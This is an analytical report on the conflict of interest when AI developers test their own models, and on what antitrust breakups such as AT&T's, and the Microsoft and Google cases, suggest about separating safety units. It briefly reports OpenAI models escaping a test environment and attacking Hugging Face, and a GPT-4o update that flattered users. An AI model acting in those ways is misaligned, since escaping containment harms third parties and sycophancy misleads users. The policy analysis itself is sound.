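# Antitrust breakups and the independence of AI developers' safety and evaluation units

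## The conflict of interest inside an AI developer and what a breakup is meant to do

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies earn money by selling access to their models, and they also employ the teams that research safety, build safeguards, test the models for dangers and advise on whether to release them. The term "safety unit" covers all of these teams, whether or not they belong to a single department.

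An AI developer has a conflict of interest when its own safety unit evaluates its models, and one proposed remedy is to make that unit a separate company. Governments have split integrated firms before, mostly under antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses. Those splits provide evidence of what happens when a unit leaves its parent but the two still have to deal with each other. How well this evidence applies to AI developers depends on what a safety unit does and what it needs for that work.

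### What a safety unit does

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, is a useful guide to the work because it assigns tasks step by step. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Some details will change, since a rewrite was under way in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

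Safety research is the least visible part. Researchers study how a model arrives at its behaviour and how people could keep control of it. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 open letter by Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, describes the jobs the three held at OpenAI until the company dismissed them. Korbak studied whether humans can follow a model's written reasoning well enough to catch misbehaviour, and why this had become harder with OpenAI's newest models. Wang helped lead a programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni studied misalignment, in which models pursue aims their makers did not intend.

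Safeguards are measures meant to keep a model's dangerous abilities from being used. Engineers can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter hazardous material out of its training data, check customers' identities or cut off its access to the internet.

Evaluation means structured testing of a model for dangerous abilities or unsafe behaviour. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. A model at the High threshold significantly increases existing risks of severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards while it is still in development. The company runs automated tests first and can follow them with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous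 behaviour. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools. If the model's inner workings are secret, only the developer can supply that version.

Monitoring continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Automated systems flag suspicious requests and actions, and human investigators follow up. This is expensive. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

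OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, advises on release. Staff send it one report on the test results and another on the safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions. OpenAI expects it to reduce the risk through steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

OpenAI's Astra model went through this process in 2026. The company's August 2026 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Further tests confirmed that it did. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The finding triggered a requirement for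 stronger safeguards.

### Where the conflict lies

An AI developer earns revenue when it releases a model and loses ground to rivals when it waits. It also pays the staff who might recommend waiting, decides how many to employ, and can release the model against their advice.

Under OpenAI's written rules, "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, picks its chair and funds its work. Leadership also makes every final decision on release, including any decision to accept the remaining risk, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse a decision, but it has to know about it first. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, noted that under an earlier version of the rules,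 the board relied for its information on groups whose membership the chief executive controlled. The 2025 version keeps leadership's power of appointment.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes the general problem as companies "checking their own homework", a practice with a poor record in other industries. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) finds that developers' control extends to testers who are not on their payroll. Because developers hold the data, the logs and the models, they largely determine what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public gets to read.

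A company can have a conflict of interest and still behave well. The best-documented episodes in which the conflict may have mattered involve OpenAI, and some are much stronger evidence than others.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 and now sometimes had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, and one current tester called the change reckless. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, as *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) noted. Eight sources give the report some weight, but all of them were anonymous, and a shorter test is not always a worse one. In its new framework, dated four days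 after the story, OpenAI argues that more frequent releases call for automated tests that scale. Automation could explain some of the reduction in testing time, but it is a weaker explanation for the tester's complaint and the reported cut in resources.

The firmest evidence of this conflict is OpenAI's own review of a spring 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to the review, some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but formal evaluations and user trials looked good, and the company had no release test for this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update, later withdrew it, and called the launch "the wrong call". This could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith, because the people who weighed the testers' hunch against data showing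 users' approval ran a business that depends on that approval.

The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni in autumn 2026 are much harder to interpret. Earlier that year, OpenAI models under test had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a repository on which much open-source AI depends. OpenAI asked METR, an outside research organisation, to audit the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported Korbak's statement that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him over the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI gave a different account. CBS News, in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, quoted its statement that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company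 did not connect the firings with METR, and it has not published the specifics, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Nobody disputes that OpenAI, while under audit, employed METR's technical contact and had the power to dismiss him. Korbak and colleagues wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

Developers sometimes hold back to their own disadvantage, as OpenAI did when it slowed Astra. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, including employees who feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The article also includes Anthropic's reply that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security work. The delays are better evidence than the fears, because the fears concern decisions that executives have yet to make.

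There is also a case for keeping safety staff close to the people who build the models. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety and research teams under one vice-president. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. Weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, although it does not dispute that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes both criticism of such an arrangement and an argument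 for it, which is that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Similarly, Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that a developer's responsibility "starts in training" and covers the company's own use of its models. If so, a separate company that first sees a model shortly before release is too late to do much of the work.

### Ways to separate a unit

A company is vertically integrated when it owns successive stages of making and selling a product, such as a telephone company that owns both the local lines and the long-distance network. A developer that trains, tests and sells a model fits this definition only loosely, because it uses the testing to inform an internal decision rather than selling it to customers.

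Antitrust lawyers distinguish two broad kinds of remedy. A structural remedy changes who owns what, while a conduct remedy leaves ownership alone and orders the firm to act, or not act, in a certain way. For example, a conduct remedy might require an AI developer to give outside evaluators the same access its own testers have.

Divestiture is the transfer of part of a company to new ownership, often under a court or agency order. In a sale, a buyer acquires the unit. In a spin-off, the unit becomes its own company and its shares go to the parent's existing shareholders. Functional separation keeps the unit in the corporate group but gives it its own management, staff and rules for dealing with the rest of the group.

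Caputo's proposal for OpenAI comes close to functional separation. He modeled it on independent US agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The board would ratify appointments to the safety bodies, whose members would have protection from removal and a fund that did not depend on the company's growth. He conceded that this would slow decisions. His own history of OpenAI suggests a more serious weakness, which is that protections inside a company last only while the people with power over the company leave them in place. The board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but within days he was back and that board was out. This weakness is the main reason to consider changing the owners as well.

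A spin-off changes the owners' incentives less than one might expect. Suppose two investors, Anna and Ben, own a developer worth $100 billion, including a testing unit worth $2 billion.

| | Who owns the developer | Who owns the testing company |
|---|---|---|
| Before the split | Anna 60%, Ben 40% | Still part of the developer |
| First day after a spin-off | Anna 60%, Ben 40% | Anna 60%, Ben 40% |
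| First day after a sale to an outsider | Anna 60%, Ben 40% | The buyer 100% |

Suppose that passing a doubtful model would add $1 billion to the developer's value and take $100 million off the testing company's through lost reputation. After a spin-off, Anna would gain $600 million on her developer shares and lose $60 million on her testing shares, leaving her $540 million better off. Trading may give the two companies different shareholders over time, but large investors can keep holding both. If the testing company were instead sold to an outside buyer with no stake in the developer, the buyer would lose $100 million from the pass. But if the developer is the tester's only customer, the buyer may fear losing that contract more than losing reputation.

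### What antitrust breakups were for

Governments designed antitrust breakups to restore competition, not to make an evaluator impartial. The typical target controlled something its rivals needed while competing against them, so it had a motive to treat them badly. The standard example is the AT&T breakup of 1984, which separated the local telephone companies from the long-distance business. Such a remedy succeeds if rivals get fair terms. It does not require the separated unit to judge its former parent, but a safety unit exists to do that, and must sometimes recommend against a product worth billions.

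Comparing an antitrust breakup to the separation of an AI developer's safety and evaluation unit needs to be justified. Both try to remove a motive by changing ownership, whereas a conduct remedy would leave the motive in place and police the behaviour. In both, the two sides must also keep dealing with each other after the split, and the older antitrust cases show how those dealings went.

However, competition is also one of the pressures on safety testing. City AM linked the shorter tests to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. More competition among developers could increase that pressure. Competition among testers carries a different risk, because a developer that can choose its tester may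 choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors. The telephone cases are therefore good evidence of what a unit still needs after a split, but they reveal little about whether it will judge honestly. Auditors and credit rating agencies are a closer comparison on that question, because they judge the clients who pay them.

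### What a separated unit still needs

Remaining dependence means anything a separated unit still needs from its former parent or from the firm it judges. It comes in five kinds, and each amounts to a question that one can put to a telephone company as well as to a testing company:

- Inputs: which goods or services, such as equipment, software or computing power, must the unit still get from the other company?
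- Access: who decides when, and how closely, the unit may connect to or examine the other company's systems?
- Data: which records does the unit need that only the other company holds?
- Money: who pays the unit, and can the payer cut the fee or take the work elsewhere?
- Staff: where does the unit find its people, and where do they expect to work next?

The last question matters more than it may seem, because the field is so small. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an evaluation company, before he joined OpenAI. Apollo is now one of the outside groups with evaluators embedded at OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Miles Brundage led a team at OpenAI until 2024 and now argues for independent audits of companies like it. Such moves spread scarce expertise, but they also give testers reason to think about future employers. Brundage and colleagues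 recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and audit roles.

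## When a court will order a breakup: Microsoft and Google

A US court can break up a company only to remedy a legal wrong. A judge who thought an AI developer should not test its own models could not use antitrust law to separate the testers unless the developer had broken that law. Even a proven violation often does not lead to a breakup. Since 2000, federal judges have found that Microsoft and Google illegally protected monopolies, but neither company has been broken up.

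### What the government has to prove

The main statutes are the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914. To win a breakup at trial, the government has to get through four steps:

1. Violation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and Section 2 prohibits winning or keeping a monopoly by unfair means. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers and share purchases that may substantially lessen competition. Having a monopoly is legal if the company earned it with a better product.
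2. Market. The government usually has to define the product and the region in which companies compete. In a Section 2 case it must also show that the defendant dominates that market.
3. Harm to competition. The conduct must weaken the process by which rivals win customers. Harm to the public, or to a single rival, does not meet this requirement by itself.
4. Remedy. The court's order has to fit the harm. A judge may not use it to punish the company or to create the most competitive industry imaginable.

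Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out the current test for the fourth step in *United States v. Google LLC* (2025). A court normally first orders the company to stop the illegal conduct. It can go further, for example by making the company share something it gained illegally. But it needs "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the company's market power before it changes who owns what. The government does not have to prove that the monopoly would have collapsed without the illegal conduct, because nobody can reconstruct what would have happened. But it does need more than the reasonable inference that is enough to prove a violation. Courts have mostly ordered divestiture where a company built its monopoly through mergers, and where they thought milder measures would fail.

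Supporters of divestiture usually quote *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (1961), in which the U.S. Supreme Court called the remedy "simple, relatively easy to administer, and sure" and did not accept economic hardship as a defence. Du Pont, a chemical company, had acquired 23% of General Motors' shares, and the stake shielded most of the carmaker's purchases of finishes and fabrics from competition. General Motors was already a separate company, so du Pont could give up the shares without moving any employees. *Divestiture of Illegally Held Assets*, a comment in the Michigan Law Review, warned that the Court's phrase oversimplifies matters when a company has to give up working assets. Separating a developer's safety unit would take more than a transfer of shares, because the unit consists of people, software and access to unreleased models.

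### Microsoft, 2000 and 2001

In the 1990s most personal computers ran Microsoft Windows. Two newer technologies, the Netscape browser and the Java programming language, threatened that position because developers might have used them to write programs that did not depend on Windows. Microsoft blocked many of the ways Netscape and Java could reach users. The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, found that this violated the Sherman Act, and in June 2000 he ordered Microsoft to split in two. One company would have kept the operating system and the other the applications.

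A year later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the central finding of illegal monopoly but vacated the order to split the company, because Jackson had not held a hearing to take evidence on the remedy or adequately explained why he chose it. The appeals court had also rejected part of the case against Microsoft, so the remedy no longer matched the violations. Because Jackson had talked to reporters about the case while it was under way, the court sent it back to a different judge.

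The other reasons matter more for later cases. Jackson had expressly declined to find that Microsoft would have lost its position without the illegal conduct. The appeals court told his successor that if the causal link proved unconvincing, divestiture might be the wrong remedy. The new judge also had to reconsider whether a split suited Microsoft, which argued that it was a unitary company, one not assembled from separate businesses. A court can often split a company built through mergers along the old boundaries between the merged businesses, but a unitary company has no such boundaries. The appeals court did not decide whether Microsoft was unitary, but it named logistical difficulty as one apparent reason why courts had not dissolved unitary companies.

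None of this ruled out a breakup, but the Justice Department stopped asking for one in September 2001. It settled for conduct remedies, including a duty to disclose the technical interfaces that other companies' software needed to work with Windows.

### Google's search engine and the Chrome browser

Google paid Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the exclusive default on their devices. The contracts covered about half of all US searches, and in August 2024 Mehta ruled that Google had illegally used them to maintain its monopoly. Chrome, Google's web browser, sends a further 20% of US searches to Google by default. The Justice Department then asked Mehta to make Google sell the browser, but he refused on 2 September 2025.

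Mehta accepted that Chrome helps keep Google dominant. But the illegal contracts concerned other companies' devices, and the government had not shown that milder remedies would fail without a sale. The government's own economist expected the sale to move only about 7% of the market to rivals. Google had also won users lawfully, by running a very good search engine, and Mehta could not attribute enough of its dominance to the illegal contracts. Finally, more than 80% of Chrome's users were outside the United States, which was the only market at issue.

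Mehta's practical objection to selling Chrome is relevant to a safety unit. He wrote that a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", because Chrome does not run as a standalone business. It uses Google's finance, marketing and personnel departments. Google's engineers and systems handle its sign-ins, data storage and security, and private software connections to Google provide features such as translation and warnings about dangerous websites. The evidence included testimony from the Google executive in charge of Chrome, who had an interest in making a sale look difficult. The government replied that a new owner could rebuild these services or obtain them from Google. Mehta doubted this and expected users to end up with a worse browser.

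Google has to share data instead of selling Chrome. A search engine improves by recording what people search for and which results they click, and Google received nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined. The illegal contracts helped it build that lead. Mehta therefore ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index (its catalogue of the web) and some of its records of users' behaviour, but none of its advertising data. Google must also supply these competitors with search results and search ads, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they develop their own technology. It may still pay for default placement, but not for exclusivity. The order lasts six years, with a technical committee to help enforce it.

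Such an order is the nearest precedent for forcing an AI developer to open its records to outside evaluators. It still leaves the parties much to dispute. According to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*, Google has complained to the court that the government is demanding measures that go beyond the ruling.

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the Justice Department asked the appeals court to reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to throw out the whole verdict, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The advocacy group Public Knowledge urged the court in a brief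 to order the sale of Chrome, according to MediaPost's *Google Should Be Forced To Shed Chrome, Advocacy Group Argues* (2026). The parties asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

### Google's advertising business and Meta

The government had a better case for divestiture in its second lawsuit against Google. Websites that sell advertising space use a program called an ad server to manage the space and an exchange to auction it. Google owns a leading example of each, DFP and AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally forced websites to use DFP if they wanted full access to AdX. Vaheesan (2026) notes in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Google acquired DFP when it bought DoubleClick. The case therefore involved a business that had once been separate.

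Brinkema's order of 2 September 2026 still rejected both the divestiture of AdX and a proposal to make DFP's auction software open source, according to *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026). She found divestiture "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), she reasoned that a breakup would be too complex, that the government had no committed buyer, and that AI might unsettle the advertising market anyway. Google must instead let DFP work with rival exchanges on the same terms as AdX, under a court-appointed monitor, for six years rather than the fifteen the government had requested.

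Montoya and Vaheesan both work against monopolies and disliked the result. Vaheesan makes a fair legal objection that, under *du Pont*, hardship to the defendant is no reason to withhold an effective remedy. In Montoya's account, Brinkema's answer was that conduct remedies would achieve the same end.

One of the government's arguments also applies to safety testing. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that the government warned Google could keep favouring itself by adjusting its algorithms in ways too difficult to detect. Conduct remedies are weakest where outsiders cannot see the misconduct, and outsiders would also struggle to tell a rushed safety test from a sound one. The whole reason for separating a safety unit is to remove an incentive, but according to Montoya, Brinkema held that courts do not impose structural remedies to provide "certainty"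 that a monopolist has no incentive to break the law again.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, lost its case against Meta before the court had to decide on a breakup. The agency wanted Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which the company had bought in 2012 and 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta currently held a monopoly, since Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts the two agencies' record in breakup cases against big technology companies at no wins and three losses, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come.

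### Applying the test to a safety unit

If a developer's managers press its safety unit to approve a model too soon, the model may harm customers and people who have never used it. But rivals can still offer their own models to the same customers. The developer has not made an agreement with a competitor, bought one or shut one out, so there is no antitrust violation to remedy.

A safety unit also has no market of its own, because it advises the developer's managers and sells nothing. Chrome has users and AdX has advertisers, so a court can work out who competes with them. The developer does sell AI models, but the government would have to show that it dominates that market, and the Meta case shows how the existence of rivals can defeat such a claim. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, describes competition among the leading developers as intense. He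 also cites work by the research organisation RAND suggesting that the market has some features of a natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. If one developer pulled far ahead, the government could prove dominance more easily.

Even after proving a violation, a plaintiff would have trouble justifying the forced sale of a safety unit. If a dominant developer had kept rivals out through exclusive contracts with cloud companies, a court could cancel the contracts, but selling the safety unit would not let the rivals back in. Mehta thought the link between the violation and the remedy was too weak even for Chrome, which carries a fifth of US searches. A safety unit would also be harder to detach than Chrome, because its staff build safeguards into models during training and its testers need special versions of the models that only the developer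 can supply.

A biased safety judgment could harm competition in one situation. A company that controls a phone operating system might review rivals' AI apps before allowing them onto its phones, and shut out good ones on false safety grounds. Even then, a court would probably begin by ordering the company to apply the same standards to everyone.

The best argument on the other side is that safety is part of a product's quality, and a monopolist can harm customers by letting quality decline as well as by raising prices. The Supreme Court listed safety among the things that competition improves in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a case about engineers who had agreed not to compete on price. On this view, a dominant developer that had illegally shut out rivals could be liable for the safety its customers lost as a result. The argument is sound, but it strengthens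 only the third step, not the fourth. If customers got unsafe models because rivals were missing, the fitting remedy would be to bring back the rivals. Competition also mainly improves what buyers can see and care about. Someone who buys an AI model to write software may not notice, or mind, that it would also help a stranger attack a hospital.

A merger offers a more practical route. If a developer bought an independent testing company that also worked for its rivals, the rivals could lose a supplier or fear for their secrets. The government could challenge the purchase under the Clayton Act and seek to restore the testing company's recent independence. It could also negotiate, since companies that want a merger approved often agree to sell assets. A settlement can go further than a judge would after a trial, as AT&T's did when it agreed to the breakup of 1984. In principle, a developer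 might even offer to separate its own safety unit, but the government could hardly insist on that unless the separation addressed some harm from the merger. A developer that never makes a large acquisition would never face the demand.

### Powers outside antitrust law

The FTC can investigate a developer's safety claims without proving a monopoly. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was investigating both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. If a developer told customers that it had tested a model thoroughly when it had not, the FTC could treat the claim as deception. Consumer protection law addresses the problem of biased safety judgments much more directly than antitrust law does, but these cases usually end in orders about conduct. The FTC's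 2019 privacy settlement with Facebook, for example, required regular reviews by an outside assessor but did not break up the company.

Congress could also order a separation directly. Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, described earlier examples in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). In 1906, Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced, because a railroad with its own coal mine had a reason to give rival mines worse service. Later laws kept banks out of most other kinds of business. Each law covered a whole industry in advance, so nobody had to prove that a particular company had abused its position. Khan argued for similar rules for dominant online platforms, partly because a ban on holding two conflicting roles is easier to enforce than a ban on abusing them. Such a rule would address the government's complaint about undetectable changes to Google's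 algorithms.

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman extended this thinking to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They describe the industry as a stack of layers, from chips and cloud computing up to models and applications, and propose separating some of them. Otherwise, a cloud company that also made models could favour its own over its customers' models. Separating the layers would protect businesses that depend on a powerful supplier. A law separating safety units would need a different justification, such as the principle that a company should not judge its own product.

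Congress can adopt that justification, but a court in an antitrust case cannot. Congress could also decide who pays the separated unit and which models and records the developer must show it, questions that a change of ownership alone would leave open. However, Congress may never agree on such a law, and a separation based on how safety teams are organized today could fit badly a few years later. State laws on outside audits are a more limited use of legislation that leaves ownership unchanged.

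### The risk of collusion when rivals share an evaluator

A separated evaluation company would depend less on its former parent if it also worked for other developers. But competitors that work through a shared evaluator can face liability under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

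The antitrust risk depends on what the developers agree to. If each one hires the same evaluator separately and makes its own release decisions, there is little to object to. If the evaluator tells one client about another's unreleased models, rivals may learn enough to compete less hard. The riskiest arrangement, which also gives the evaluator the most power over releases, is an agreement that nobody will release a model until the evaluator approves it. A court could see this as an agreement to restrict output, which Felstead identifies as the main legal problem with coordinated pauses in AI development.

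Fear of a lawsuit can discourage even harmless cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only already public models, and Felstead suggests that antitrust worries may have been the reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. It guarantees review under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. It does not cover agreements to restrict output.

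Regulators have eased such fears before. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department issued a statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposed a similar statement for AI safety. In December 2024 the agencies instead withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

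The matter became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem and wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least make them possible.

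The government's first reaction was cool. Three days later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to build a barrier that keeps smaller rivals out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Ferguson may be more open to guidance than to an exemption, because he voted against withdrawing the collaboration guidelines in 2024.

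On 18 September, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this will make subscriptions less valuable. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation. Huamani describes their evidence as largely public statements. The plaintiffs will have to show that these statements amounted to an agreement, since executives can support the same idea without promising one another anything.

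Many antitrust specialists would prefer guidance to a new exemption. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many welcomed guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts, but they did not always side with industry. One pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

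Another contributor to the Chamber's discussion raised *Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their agreement to limit price competition was needed to prevent unsafe buildings. Developers that agreed to obey a common evaluator might likewise be unable to justify lost competition by pointing to safer models. They could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance and issue a business review letter. Without that assurance, the cautious course is for each developer to hire the evaluator separately and decide on release alone, which leaves the final decision with the company that profits from the model.

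## The AT&amp;T breakup of 1984

In January 1982, AT&T, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, agreed to the most extensive corporate breakup in American history. It settled about three weeks before the end of a trial that was going badly for the company. On 1 January 1984 it gave up its local telephone businesses and kept its long-distance network, factories and research laboratories. AT&T and the local companies now had separate managers and accounts, but almost every long-distance call still needed both.

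### The Bell System and the case against it

Americans called AT&T and its subsidiaries the Bell System. *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture* (Gilroy, 1984) describes a single network that covered every stage of the business. Twenty-two wholly owned local companies ran the wires into homes and offices. The Long Lines division carried calls between states, Western Electric made the equipment and Bell Laboratories did the research. The Bell System was the largest corporation in the world, with $150 billion in assets and almost a million employees, and it served about 80% of the country's telephones.

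The U.S. Department of Justice sued AT&T in November 1974. Its *Complaint* accused the company of illegally monopolizing telephone service and telephone equipment. The case rested on AT&T's control of the local wires. MCI, a new long-distance company, could send calls between cities by microwave radio, but it could not afford to run a second wire to every house. It needed AT&T's local companies to pick up each call at one end and deliver it at the other. AT&T also owned Long Lines, which competed with MCI, so the local companies had a reason to connect MCI late, badly or at a high price. The government also claimed that AT&T used revenue from its monopoly services to hold its long-distance prices below what rivals could match.

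Equipment makers had a similar complaint. The local companies bought nearly everything from Western Electric, which made $6.2 billion of its $7 billion in 1973 sales inside the Bell System. A manufacturer with a cheaper or better switch, the machine that connects telephone lines, had few other large customers. Evidence at the trial indicated that Western Electric also learned the local companies' technical requirements months before its competitors did.

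Orders to treat rivals fairly had not worked. The trial judge, Harold Greene, recounted this history in a later opinion, *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (Greene, 1987). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate telephone service, had ordered AT&T to give MCI certain connections in 1971, 1973 and 1974, but MCI did not get everything it needed until 1978, after two appeals court rulings. A former head of the FCC's telephone bureau testified that the agency relied largely on the Bell System for technical information. The Justice Department argued that no set of conduct rules could control a company its regulators understood so poorly.

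The Justice Department had first asked AT&T to give up Western Electric and partly separate the local companies from Long Lines. By 1981, its new antitrust chief, William Baxter, instead wanted the regulated monopoly and the competitive businesses under different owners, and he was willing to let AT&T keep Western Electric, according to History of Computer Communications' *Antitrust, Computer Inquiry II and the Break-up of AT&T*.

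### The settlement and the seven new companies

In September 1981 Greene refused to dismiss the case. He said the government's evidence showed that the Bell System had broken the law in a number of ways over a long period, according to a newspaper account in the Congressional Research Service's *Restructuring the U.S. Domestic Telephone Industry*. AT&T settled on 8 January 1982 without admitting anything, and was released from a 1956 settlement that had kept it out of computers and other unregulated businesses.

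The new agreement was a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce as an order. Greene could not rewrite it, but he could refuse to approve it, and he used that power to obtain ten changes. One gave the local companies the Yellow Pages, and another let them sell telephones, though not make them. He approved the revised decree on 24 August 1982 and AT&T's detailed reorganization plan on 5 August 1983.

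The plan grouped the 22 local companies into seven regional companies: Ameritech, Bell Atlantic, BellSouth, NYNEX, Pacific Telesis, Southwestern Bell and U S West. They took about 77% of the Bell System's assets and 60 to 70% of its employees. AT&T spun off the regional companies by giving its shareholders one share in each for every ten AT&T shares they held.

The plan also divided the Bell System's territory into 161 calling areas. A regional company could carry calls within an area, while AT&T and its rivals carried calls from one area to another. The regional companies and the long-distance carriers therefore needed several things from each other.

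| What a company needed | Who needed it | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, software and repairs | Regional companies | AT&T and, increasingly, other manufacturers |
| Large customers for that equipment | AT&T | Regional companies |
| Connections to callers' homes and offices | AT&T and other long-distance companies | Regional companies |
| Payments for those connections | Regional companies | AT&T and other long-distance companies |
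| Bills sent to telephone customers | AT&T | Regional companies |

### Equipment from Western Electric

The regional companies could not simply stop buying from AT&T, because Western Electric had made most of the switches they inherited, and a switch usually stays in place for 20 to 40 years while technicians replace its parts. The decree ended the old supply contracts but required AT&T to provide the regional companies with research, manufacturing and support on a priority basis until 1 September 1987. The regional companies also received free use of AT&T's existing patents and any issued in the next five years. Companies now often handle this kind of dependence with a transition services agreement, under which the seller keeps running systems or supplying services for the divested business for a time.

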